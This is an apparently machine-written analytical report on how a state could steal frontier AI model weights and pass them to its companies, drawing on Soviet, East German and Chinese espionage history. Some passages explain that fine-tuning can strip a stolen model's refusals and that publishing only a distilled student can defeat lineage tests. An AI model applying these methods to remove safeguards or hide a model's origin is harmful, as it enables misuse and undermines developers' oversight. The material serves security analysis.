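# How AI model weights stolen by a state could reach its companies and the public

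## What stolen weights are and the steps between theft and public release

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of calculations, and turns the result back into text. A large model has billions of weights, which determine what those calculations do. Training starts with weights that produce gibberish and gradually adjusts them until the output is useful. The trained weights are stored in a file that can be copied like any other, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

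The file is very expensive to make but cheap to copy. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by an international team of experts. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes security researchers at RAND, an American research institute, as saying that in some cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

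Many developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, therefore keep the weights private and sell access through a service they control. Models kept this way are called closed models. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Open-weight is not quite the same as open source, because companies that publish weights usually withhold their training data and training code. Since this is normal practice, a company could publish a stolen model without explaining where it came from, and nobody would find the omission odd.

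A state whose intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights could keep them for its own use. It could also pass them to a domestic company, which could publish a model made from them. China is the main case because Chinese companies have become leading publishers of open-weight models and most public accusations of copying concern them. The steps would be the same for any state with a capable intelligence service and an AI industry.

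### What the holder of the file can do

To guard against misuse, the developer of a closed model trains it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. The developer also runs filters that screen questions and answers, keeps logs, and bans customers who break the rules. A thief who copies the weights also copies the effects of the refusal training, but the filters, logs and bans remain on the developer's machines.

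Stolen weights still carry the model's refusals, but a determined holder can remove them. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, at far lower cost than the original training. Developers use it to instil refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can use it to remove them. Bengio and colleagues list several methods: training the model on harmful examples, deleting code meant to block harmful uses, and reversing the earlier safety training. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compared the model to a helper, saying that some companies control your dealings with the helper and others let you take it home.

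Developers who plan to release a model's weights can filter dangerous material out of its training data. Bengio and colleagues describe this as ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than protections added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. OpenAI tested its own open-weight models by fine-tuning them for harmful uses, and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. A developer that expects its weights to remain private has less reason to take these precautions, so a stolen closed model might be easier to misuse than an equally capable open-weight model. Closed models are also more capable on average.

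The developer also has no control over a stolen copy on someone else's computers. When it runs a model as a service, it can suspend an account, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. While only one intelligence agency has the copy, that agency's purposes at least limit the number of users. Publication permanently removes this limit. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep sharing it.

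### The chain from theft to release

The probability that stolen weights reach the public by way of a company is the product of three factors:

P(public release) = P(theft) × P(hand-over given theft) × P(publication given hand-over)

Theft means that a state body obtains the weights of a closed frontier model. Hand-over means that it passes the weights, or anything made with them, to a company. Publication means that the company releases the stolen model or a model derived from it, either by further training the stolen weights or by training a new model on the stolen model's outputs. Since a company can publish only what it has received, and a state can hand over only what it has taken, multiplying the probabilities of the three steps, each conditional on the one before, gives the exact probability of this route. The product somewhat understates the total chance that a stolen model becomes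 public because it leaves out other routes, such as an officer leaking the weights without authorization or a second thief stealing them from the state.

The word "given" matters because the last two factors are conditional on the steps before them. Chinese AI companies publish models frequently, but their ordinary rate of publication is a poor estimate of the last factor because it describes companies releasing work they can acknowledge as their own. A company that had received stolen weights from an intelligence service would face a different choice, possibly while the service monitored it. Similarly, the middle factor applies only to a state that has stolen a model, and its purpose in stealing the model bears on whether it shares the weights.

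Fear of detection mainly affects the last two factors, hand-over and publication. A service may also worry about being caught during the break-in, but once it has the weights and nobody has noticed, it can keep the theft secret by not sharing them. Handing them to a company involves engineers and executives who may talk, and outsiders can observe how the company's model then behaves. Publication gives the victim the weights themselves, on which it can run a lineage test, a statistical test of whether one model descends from another. Exposure, meaning that the victim or its government learns of the theft or how it was done, could hurt both the service and the company. The service could lose access it was counting on to steal the next model. The company could face punishment abroad. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that in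 July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary raised the prospect of sanctions on Chinese companies merely for training on the outputs of American models.

Because the same fear drives both hand-over and publication, estimating their probabilities separately and multiplying them understates the chance that both happen. To use invented numbers, suppose a thieving state is equally likely to be cautious or bold. A cautious state hands the weights to a company with probability 0.1, and the company then publishes them with probability 0.1. For a bold state, those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The average chance of hand-over is 0.45 and the average chance of publication is 0.3, which multiply to 0.135. The true chance that both happen is half of 0.01 plus half of 0.4, or 0.205, about one and a half times as much. Most hand-overs come from bold states, so a hand-over is evidence that publication is more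 likely than it seemed beforehand.

### Four things that people call model theft

People use "stealing a model" for at least four different events, and only one of them follows the chain from its beginning.

- **State theft and hand-over.** An intelligence service steals the weights and gives them, or something made with them, to a company. This is the subject.
- **The employee's start-up.** An insider takes his employer's secrets to a business of his own, as American prosecutors allege of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom they charged in 2024 with copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres. The thief and the beneficiary are the same man, so no state has to decide whether to share.
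- **Querying a rival's service.** A company sends a very large number of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. The name for this is distillation: a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The company never touches the teacher's weights.
- **Criminal theft from a host.** Criminals break into a firm that stores or runs models for others and take what they find, usually for money.

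Distillation causes most of the confusion, because American officials and companies often call it theft. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of putting 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). OpenAI made a similar complaint about a campaign in July 2026 that it linked to people connected with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. OpenAI said the operators broke into no databases but induced the models to reveal their reasoning, according to the Russian magazine Xakep's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026). China denies that its developers have used distillation unfairly, as Shepard and Eastland note.

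Events outside this report's subject can still be evidence about parts of it. Insider cases can help show how secrets leave a company and what prosecutors can prove. Distillation cases can help show whether companies will build on a rival's model when they expect to be accused of it. A state could also distill a model it had stolen, without the developer being able to monitor its use. Criminal break-ins show where weights are left exposed and how long victims take to notice.

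### The public record

Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances" of weight theft itself. No leading developer appears to have confirmed one since. This is weaker evidence that no theft has happened than it seems. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers, and an intelligence service that capable would try to leave no trace. If, purely for illustration, four in five such thefts stayed out of public view, the absence of public reports would lower the odds that one had happened by only a fifth.

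Experts treat the threat as real. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked possible areas of work on AI security. They rated a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important. Several authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security. The ranking shows what the participants worry about, but it isn't evidence that anyone has stolen model weights.

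In April 2026 a group of senators wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, seeking better data. They asked, among other things, how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to weights, and requested answers by 20 May, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). The letters also asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). No answers seem to have become public.

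At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to weights, and for an account of the companies' defences. He wrote that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI at once. The Chinese embassy and the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment from Alexandra Alper, who reported the letters for Reuters on 1 October. She wrote that there were "few known cases" of bad actors stealing weights, which is looser than "no confirmed instances" and might suggest that some exist, but she named none, so the phrase is not evidence of a confirmed theft. Any replies from the companies are not public either. The press page of the House Select Committee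 on the CCP Democrats (2026), Khanna's side of the committee, showed none on 24 October, when its newest item was three weeks old.

Two incidents come closer than anything else on record, and the older is the LLaMA leak. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta sent takedown notices to websites but could not recall the copies. There's no evidence that a state had any part in this, and Meta had already chosen to share the files outside the company, so the leak breached a licence rather than Meta's security. It also skipped the hand-over step. The leak does show that publishing weights is easy for an anonymous person with no business to lose, though a large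 AI company is not in that position.

The newer incident is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that intruders had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Its first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models. A later update, quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, said that for a limited set of accounts the company had found "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". On the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, explicitly listed unfinished model weights among the data the intruders had accessed. In the later break-in, on 23 and 24 October, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider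 and ran their own program there.

This may be the closest thing to a documented theft of weights since the *International AI Safety Report* went to press, but it is far from a state stealing a frontier model. The word "impact" leaves it unclear whether the intruders copied the model files. The models were unfinished and belonged to customers, and nobody has said publicly that any was at the frontier. At least one customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose original weights anyone could download. The suspects also appear to be criminals rather than a state. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first break-in to a well-known criminal group with financial motives and the second to cybercriminals. But Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its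 Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Fireworks tied a criminal group to the first incident and gave no information about who was responsible for the second.

The delay is probably the useful detail for the first factor in the chain. The first bulletin came out on 9 October, and the update that mentioned models followed on 9 November. If a company with hired investigators needs a month to learn that intruders reached its model files, a developer facing a quieter and more skilled intruder could take much longer, or never find out.

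The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models on 20 November. The report's public findings refer to capabilities "extracted" from American models, a word that fits distillation at least as well as the theft of weights. The report also has a classified annex, so American officials may know more than they have published.

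## When intelligence services have passed stolen technology to industry

There is no public record of what a state does with stolen weights. But intelligence services have long stolen other technology, and states have handled such theft in three main ways. In the Soviet Union and East Germany, intelligence services collected the technology that industry requested. Soviet intelligence also showed a few cleared scientists in the atomic project the material it had stolen. The United States forbids its agencies to steal trade secrets for the commercial benefit of American companies, and in 2015 China accepted a similar rule for hacking.

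The historical record probably makes sharing look more common than it is, because a service that shares stolen technology leaves order forms, deliveries and witnesses for a defector or prosecutor to find, while one that keeps it secret leaves much less evidence.

### The Soviet order book

The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials, VPK, coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons and ran a national programme to acquire Western technology. The fullest public description is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The study names no author, but the CIA directed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985). Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at this in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), where he enclosed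 a copy of the study and remarked that its graphics and style might look familiar.

Orders started with engineers in twelve industries, including aviation, electronics and shipbuilding. The VPK turned the requests it approved into a list of requirements. Each entry typically gave the ministry that wanted the item, the organization that was to get it and a spending limit. Some also named the Western company or even the person who had it. The VPK divided the list among the KGB, the military intelligence service GRU, at least four other Soviet agencies and the services of Eastern Europe. It had a fund of about half a billion roubles a year, roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power.

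According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the State Committee for Science and Technology turned to the intelligence services when it could not get something openly or legally. A Technical Center inside the committee was, according to a declassified American document in the National Archives, the clearing house for acquired technology and for the ministries' requests and reports. Each year the ministries evaluated what they had received, and the VPK sent the totals to the Communist Party's Central Committee. It also sent copies to the headquarters of the collecting agencies, which could therefore see how useful their work had been to the ministries.

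In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, and collectors met about a third of them. Intelligence services obtained around 90 percent of the items the Soviets considered most significant. By Soviet estimates, documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved five years of development and 35 million roubles. Soviet engineers also made a modified copy of Intel's 8080A microprocessor and carried the American part number over into their own.

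Much of this material went unused, however. Soviet military projects drew on only about a fifth of the 100,000 documents that arrived each year and about half of the hardware. According to the paper that Gates circulated, the time needed to field advanced weapons stayed about the same. The paper identifies the Soviet weakness as engineering, meaning turning an advanced device into something a factory can produce in quantity. It also predicted that copying would become harder as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the manufacturing steps. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) similarly notes that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends.

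The paper also served a political purpose, as Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, used it to argue that the West was subsidizing the Soviet military build-up. The savings figures came from Soviet managers who tended to exaggerate, although the paper describes them as conservative overall. Its description of the procedure is more trustworthy, since much of it probably came from the programme's own files. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, had passed thousands of the files to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982.

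One officer could betray so much because the system depended on written orders. Western governments learned from the lists what the Soviets had obtained, what they still wanted and which ministries were asking for it. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the American response, later wrote that the CIA used the lists to feed faulty chips and designs to Soviet buyers. Written orders help a service decide what to steal, but an enemy who obtains them can also learn what the service will accept.

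### What East German industry gained

East Germany ran a similar system, and its records allow a rare estimate of how much stolen technology helped the country's economy. The foreign intelligence service of the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had a science and technology department with about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. Evaluators logged each incoming item and then sent it to interested parties, usually state-run enterprises and research institutes.

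Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, trace one order from request to delivery. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, who ran the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The application received a number that identified the company, the request and the year for delivery. Three deliveries followed in 1988 from two sources, codenamed Zelter and Joker. Despite these deliveries and a Stasi branch office on Zeiss's premises, East Germany never managed to mass-produce the chip.

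To measure the effect across the economy, the two economists used a Stasi database of 189,725 pieces of information from 1968 to 1989. They took the 2,000 most frequent keywords in the database and assigned as many as they could to 16 industrial sectors. Electronics and computing received by far the most material, with about 100,000 items. They then compared the flow of stolen information with each sector's total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In simplified form, their equation was:

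change in log(West German TFP ÷ East German TFP) = β × (items received ÷ sector output) + controls

The controls included patent applications, as a stand-in for ordinary research, and how far each sector lagged at the start. β is negative if stolen information shrinks the gap. The Barcelona School of Economics' summary of the work, *The benefits of industrial espionage*, gives one standard deviation as 1.4 items per million euros of output. An increase of that size reduced the log gap by 6.9 percentage points, so β is about −0.05.

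The estimate could be misleading if the Stasi sent its spies to sectors that were about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson tried to rule this out by counting only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period and, separately, by using cases where informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the original estimate. They also found that East German spying did not predict West Germany's gap with other developed countries, which it should not have affected.

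The size of the overall gain is less certain than the direction of the effect and should be quoted with caution. The 2017 working paper put the average productivity gap between West and East Germany in 1989 at 189 percent and estimated that it would have been 6.3 points wider without espionage. In electronics the gap would have been 562 percent instead of 416. The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), estimates that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower. The two figures use different units, but a rough conversion of the 2017 estimate gives a ratio only about 2 percent lower, so the published estimate is several times as large. The estimated effect of a given increase in spying hardly changed between the versions. It was 6.9 points in the working paper, and the ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between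 East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) reports 7.3 for the published one.

Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality items, and it was largest in sectors that were already close to West Germany's technological frontier. The programme also seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the high-tech spying a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson accept that domestic research suffered but find a net gain after counting the stolen information. Both views could be right, since a programme can raise productivity for twenty years and still leave a country worse at inventing things.

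### China: convictions and allegations

Outsiders have no comparable archive for China. Most of their evidence comes from American prosecutors, who have proved that Chinese intelligence officers sought commercial technology but have found it harder to show who received it.

The 2014 indictment of five officers of the People's Liberation Army contains the most direct allegation that a company commissioned work from state hackers. A federal grand jury in Pittsburgh charged the officers, from signals unit 61398, with hacking five companies and the steelworkers' union. According to the indictment, one officer stole pipe designs for a Westinghouse nuclear plant in 2010, while Westinghouse was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. Another did programming work for a state-owned steel company, including a secret database of intelligence on the iron and steel industry. If that is true, the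 steel company was the army's customer. However, the indictment does not name the state firms or trace any stolen design to their products.

No court has tried the officers. China's foreign ministry said that the charges rested on fabricated facts and that its government and military never engage in cyber theft of trade secrets.

In 2016 US Steel, one of the hacked companies, asked the US International Trade Commission to block Chinese steel, claiming that the steelmaker Baosteel had used US Steel's stolen research to make a high-strength product. China's commerce ministry said the complaint had no factual basis, and US Steel withdrew the trade-secret claim in 2017. The withdrawal does not clear Baosteel, but US Steel had a strong incentive to prove that Baosteel had received the research and did not do so.

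Xu Yanjun was an officer in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2017 he helped arrange for an engineer from GE Aviation to give a talk at an aerospace university in Nanjing, and afterwards pressed him for details of the company's composite fan technology. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer. In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets. He received a 20-year sentence and returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. The Chinese government called the case a fabrication.

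The verdict is good evidence that a Chinese service tried to obtain commercial engine technology, but it shows little about what happens after a successful theft, because the FBI controlled what Xu received. A separate 2018 indictment from San Diego accuses other Jiangsu officers, along with hackers and recruits inside a French manufacturer's Chinese office, of targeting a jet engine between 2010 and 2015. It also alleges that a Chinese state-owned company was developing a comparable engine at the time. This suggests that the company may have been the intended recipient but doesn't establish it, and no court has tested the allegation. When China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023, it flew on imported engines made by a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran. If Chinese engineers received the designs, they had not yet produced a replacement that the airliner could use.

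*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026), a draft study, examines 164 publicly disclosed espionage incidents against American firms. China was the beneficiary in 80 percent of them. Revenue and research spending at successfully targeted firms fell by about 40 percent within five years, while firms that spies had targeted without success showed no such decline. This is consistent with stolen technology reaching competitors. Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that China gained a larger share of world exports in the affected sectors, but this industry-level comparison was less reliable than the one between firms.

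The 80 percent figure does not measure how often the Chinese state shares what it steals. Many incidents involve employees who sold or took secrets for private gain, and one example in the study is a manager who gave a Chinese competitor her employer's pricing plans for garden sprinklers. The sample also includes only thefts that became public.

American officials have also suspected states other than China. Kao and Tadepalli recount that the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, under which prosecutors charged Xu, grew out of worries about France. Pierre Marion, who led the French foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, later publicly acknowledged setting up a unit to spy on American companies. France was an allied democracy, but it had national firms that it favoured, which gave it some of the same reasons to steal for them as a communist state.

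### Kurchatov's private reading

The Soviet atomic project restricted access to stolen material much more tightly. In 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, studied reports that Soviet spies had collected on the British and American bomb programmes. He wrote to the government that the reports were enormously valuable, picked out the lines of research they supported, and listed what else he wanted the spies to find out. He then guided his colleagues towards the promising routes without telling most of them how he knew, and some apparently put it down to his intuition.

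A few more people gained access to the intelligence as the Soviet project grew. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, copied this design. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, confirmed this in the early 1990s. He insisted that his team had checked everything themselves because they could not rule out errors or disinformation.

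The Soviet Union had to build mines, reactors and processing plants to produce uranium and plutonium before it could use the stolen design. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway estimates that the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which would mean the theft saved it two or three years.

Kurchatov's arrangement kept the use of the intelligence largely secret for about four decades, but the theft itself came to light much sooner. American codebreakers reading old Soviet cables identified Fuchs in 1949, and he confessed to the British in January 1950. A service that shared stolen weights with only a few trusted engineers would face the same problem, because limiting the number of recipients does not prevent leaks from the collecting side.

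Kurchatov also placed orders, so his project differed from the VPK mainly in scale and secrecy. The cleared-expert arrangement suited a project that served only the state and had no product to sell. It would be harder to maintain in a commercial company, where the people building on the material need to understand it and may change employers.

### States that promise not to share

In January 2014 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28, a set of rules for electronic spying. It allowed agencies to collect foreign commercial information and trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, and barred them from doing so to give American companies or business sectors a competitive advantage. A footnote said that certain economic purposes, such as detecting violations of trade rules or sanctions, did not count as competitive advantage.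 A 2022 executive order replaced most of the directive but kept the ban.

The rule limits an agency's reasons for stealing from companies but does not ban such theft. The clearest parallel to stolen weights is the National Security Agency's operation against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which *Der Spiegel* and the *New York Times* reported in March 2014, describe how the agency broke into Huawei's network and obtained source code for some of its products. The White House responded that the United States does not give the intelligence it collects to American companies to make them more competitive. No evidence has emerged that an American competitor received the code. The agency apparently took the software for its own purposes and did not share it with industry, although the absence of a leak about sharing is only moderate evidence that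 none took place.

Critics find the American distinction self-serving. Snowden's documents also showed spying on Petrobras, the Brazilian state oil company, and American agencies collect intelligence that helps trade negotiators. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, wrote in 2000 that the United States had spied on European companies because they paid bribes to win contracts. He said officials took the evidence to the foreign government concerned and told the American competitor nothing. The competitor might still win the contract. A country with a technological lead also gives up relatively little by renouncing this sort of theft. As Glitz and Meyersson note, the United States itself became an industrial power partly by taking machines and skilled workers from Europe.

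The criticism is strong against the claim that American spying has no commercial effect, but weaker against the narrower claim that agencies do not hand secrets to companies. The United States has many competing private technology companies, and an agency that gave a rival's secrets to one of them would have to explain the choice to the others. This is less of a problem for a government with a few national champions, which are nominally commercial companies that it favours and expects to serve national goals.

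In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their government would not conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors." The following year FireEye, an American security company, reported that break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen sharply. But the fall began in 2014, more than a year before the promise, so the indictment, China's reorganization of its military or a move to stealthier methods may explain at least part of it. By late 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. That December, American prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against technology companies. China denied the accusations and said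 it opposed all commercial cyber theft.

Another reason the promise is a weak guide to what China would do with stolen weights is that whether a theft breaks it depends on the thief's intent. A service that took weights for military use and decided a year later to give them to a company could argue that it had kept to the letter of the agreement. The American rule has a similar gap in principle, because it also concerns the purpose of collection.

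### Linwei Ding, who stole for himself

Former Google engineer Linwei Ding is the most prominent person an American court has convicted of stealing AI secrets. His case did not involve weights, and nobody has shown that it involved an intelligence service. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*, he copied more than two thousand pages about Google's chips and the software that links thousands of them to train AI. While still employed at Google, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, while promoting the company in China, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear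 to be at the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to his application for a Shanghai talent programme, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But the application dated from late 2023, and most of the copying took place between May 2022 and April 2023. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had meant or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He let the trade-secret convictions stand. In his ruling he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according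 to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that it said had provided seed money. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported that MiraclePlus denied investing in the company. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

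Ding took the secrets first and sought official support later, the reverse of the sequence in the Soviet order book. His case still shows a demand for stolen AI technology outside the state, or at least that a thief expected to find one.

### What changes when the stolen thing is a file of weights

Copying a machine from documents usually takes skills that the documents leave out. Philosophers and sociologists call these skills tacit knowledge, meaning what practitioners can do but cannot fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s, and found that none succeeded using written sources alone and that each needed contact with people who had already made one work. The Soviet chip designers and, perhaps, the Chinese engine makers had the same difficulty on an industrial scale.

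A recipient can use stolen weights largely without the skill that went into training the model. It needs only chips, the software to run the model and a description of the model's structure. The software and description may be stored close to the weights on the victim's machines, and a competent AI team could probably reconstruct much of what was missing. Running a frontier model for many users still takes a great deal of hardware, but running it for a small group of officials and analysts takes far less.

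On the other hand, a company cannot learn from the file how to make the next model. Weights are closer to a finished product than to a blueprint, and the training methods, data and failed experiments mostly stay with the developer. Ding's files were closer to blueprints, and might have helped a competent company build better training systems for years. Stolen weights would give a company an immediate advantage, but it would fade as newer models appeared. A state that relied on stolen weights would need to keep stealing, as the Soviet Union did with Western chips, and its companies might neglect their own research, as East Germany's did.

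Glitz and Meyersson's finding about sectors near the frontier probably still applies to a company that wants to improve on the stolen model. Such a company needs engineers who could nearly have built the original, and the leading Chinese developers have them. Running the model takes much less expertise. The finding that a few good items produced most of the East German gains also applies, since one file of weights could be worth more than thousands of internal documents. Glitz and Meyersson think their results are relevant to China and Russia because of their strong central governments, according to the Barcelona School of Economics, but concede that a planned economy under embargo differs from today's market economies. The VPK's customers had no foreign investors or overseas sales to protect from sanctions.

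The most important difference is that an intelligence service with a frontier model's weights can run the model on its own computers, without help from industry. A Soviet officer with the plans for a radar had nothing useful until a factory built it, so stealing the plans without handing them over would have been largely pointless. The VPK's record of routine distribution therefore probably overstates the chance that a service would share weights it had stolen for its own use. This correction hardly applies if a company asked for the theft, because delivery was the purpose.

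Kurchatov's method of sharing would also need some adjustment. A physicist can pass off a stolen result as his own hunch, but engineers who receive a file of hundreds of billions of weights will know that their company did not train the model, and many could guess who did. To hide the theft from most of them, the state would have to limit the file to a cleared team and give everyone else something less revealing that the team had made with it.

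## Ways to hand over a stolen model, from the full file to its outputs

A state could share a stolen model without giving a company the file. It could let the company use a copy on government computers, supply training data that the copy had generated, or pass on only what its analysts had learned by studying the model. The company would get less from any of these than from the file, but fewer people would have to know about the theft and less evidence would end up in the company's own model. The estimates below of who would have to know are guesses based on how AI companies work, because there is no documented case.

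### The full weights

A company that has the file can run the model for its own customers, train it further, remove its refusals or use it to teach a smaller model. It can keep doing so after falling out with the intelligence service, because the service cannot take a copy back.

The engineers who install the model will know at once that their company didn't make it. A dozen people might be enough to run it for private research. Turning it into a product would involve far more people, because the teams that test it, fix its faults and adapt it to the company's hardware all work with it directly.

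If the company publishes the stolen model, most of the original pattern in its weights survives, even after further training. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, while models that two developers trained separately have unrelated weights, so lineage tests can compare weights to detect whether one model came from another. The company could avoid detection by these tests by keeping the stolen model in-house and publishing only a student model trained on its outputs.

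### A copy on government computers

Here the company would be like a customer of a closed model, with the state as the provider. The company's researchers could use the stolen model to write code, criticise designs or grade their own model's answers. The state could log every question and cut off access at any time. It would also have to supply the chips, which is feasible for a research team but hardly feasible for a company's millions of users.

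The researchers would need only a login, and the service could hide the model's name. But people who compare leading models for a living would probably recognise its style, and would know that no domestic company had anything as good. Almost everyone who used the copy for long might suspect where it came from.

If the researchers use the copy only as a tool, it leaves no recognisable trace in the weights of the model they are building. If they train on its answers, the result is the same as if the state had given them a dataset.

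### Training data and probability scores

The state could also run the stolen model on a large set of questions and give the company the answers. The company could train its own models on those answers repeatedly, but it couldn't ask the stolen model new questions. Useful training data has to address the weaknesses of the model being trained, so the intelligence service would need capable AI engineers of its own, or someone at the company would have to place an order for specific data, as Soviet ministries did for technology.

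A stolen model's answers are the easiest thing to disguise among the handovers that would help a company a great deal. American officials say that Chinese developers already buy access to American models from resellers, so engineers who received a large file of answers could reasonably assume that it came from one. Perhaps one or two people at the company, and possibly none, would have to know the true source. Adding the model's full probability scores would make the data more valuable, but would also reveal that it did not come from a reseller, because no reseller can obtain those scores.

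A student model trained on these answers has its own weights, so comparing them with the stolen file would show no shared origin. The student may still pick up the teacher's phrasing and mistakes. But a model trained on answers from the developer's public service could pick up the same ones, so they would point to copying without showing that anyone had stolen the weights. If the developer never released the teacher model, though, outsiders could not have queried it, and traces of it in another company's model would be strong evidence of a break-in or an inside leak.

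### Technical findings

The most cautious option follows the Kurchatov precedent. Government analysts study the stolen model and tell one trusted person at the company what they find, such as how the designers arranged its layers or how much of the model processes each word. Since the file contains little of the training recipe, the findings would only spare the company some failed experiments.

Only the person who receives the findings has to know their source. No test could detect the use of the findings, because the company might have reached the same design through published research or its own experiments. A model the company built this way would not be a derived model.

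### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to give the same probabilities as another, the teacher. They usually start with a student that already handles language reasonably well. They have both models predict the next token at every position in a piece of text, measure how far apart the predictions are, and adjust the student's weights slightly to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. They repeat this with new text until further training brings little improvement.

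The measure that training tries to reduce is the loss. At one position in the text it is:

loss = − Σ T(w) × log S(w)

T(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, S(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Developers average the result over all positions. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

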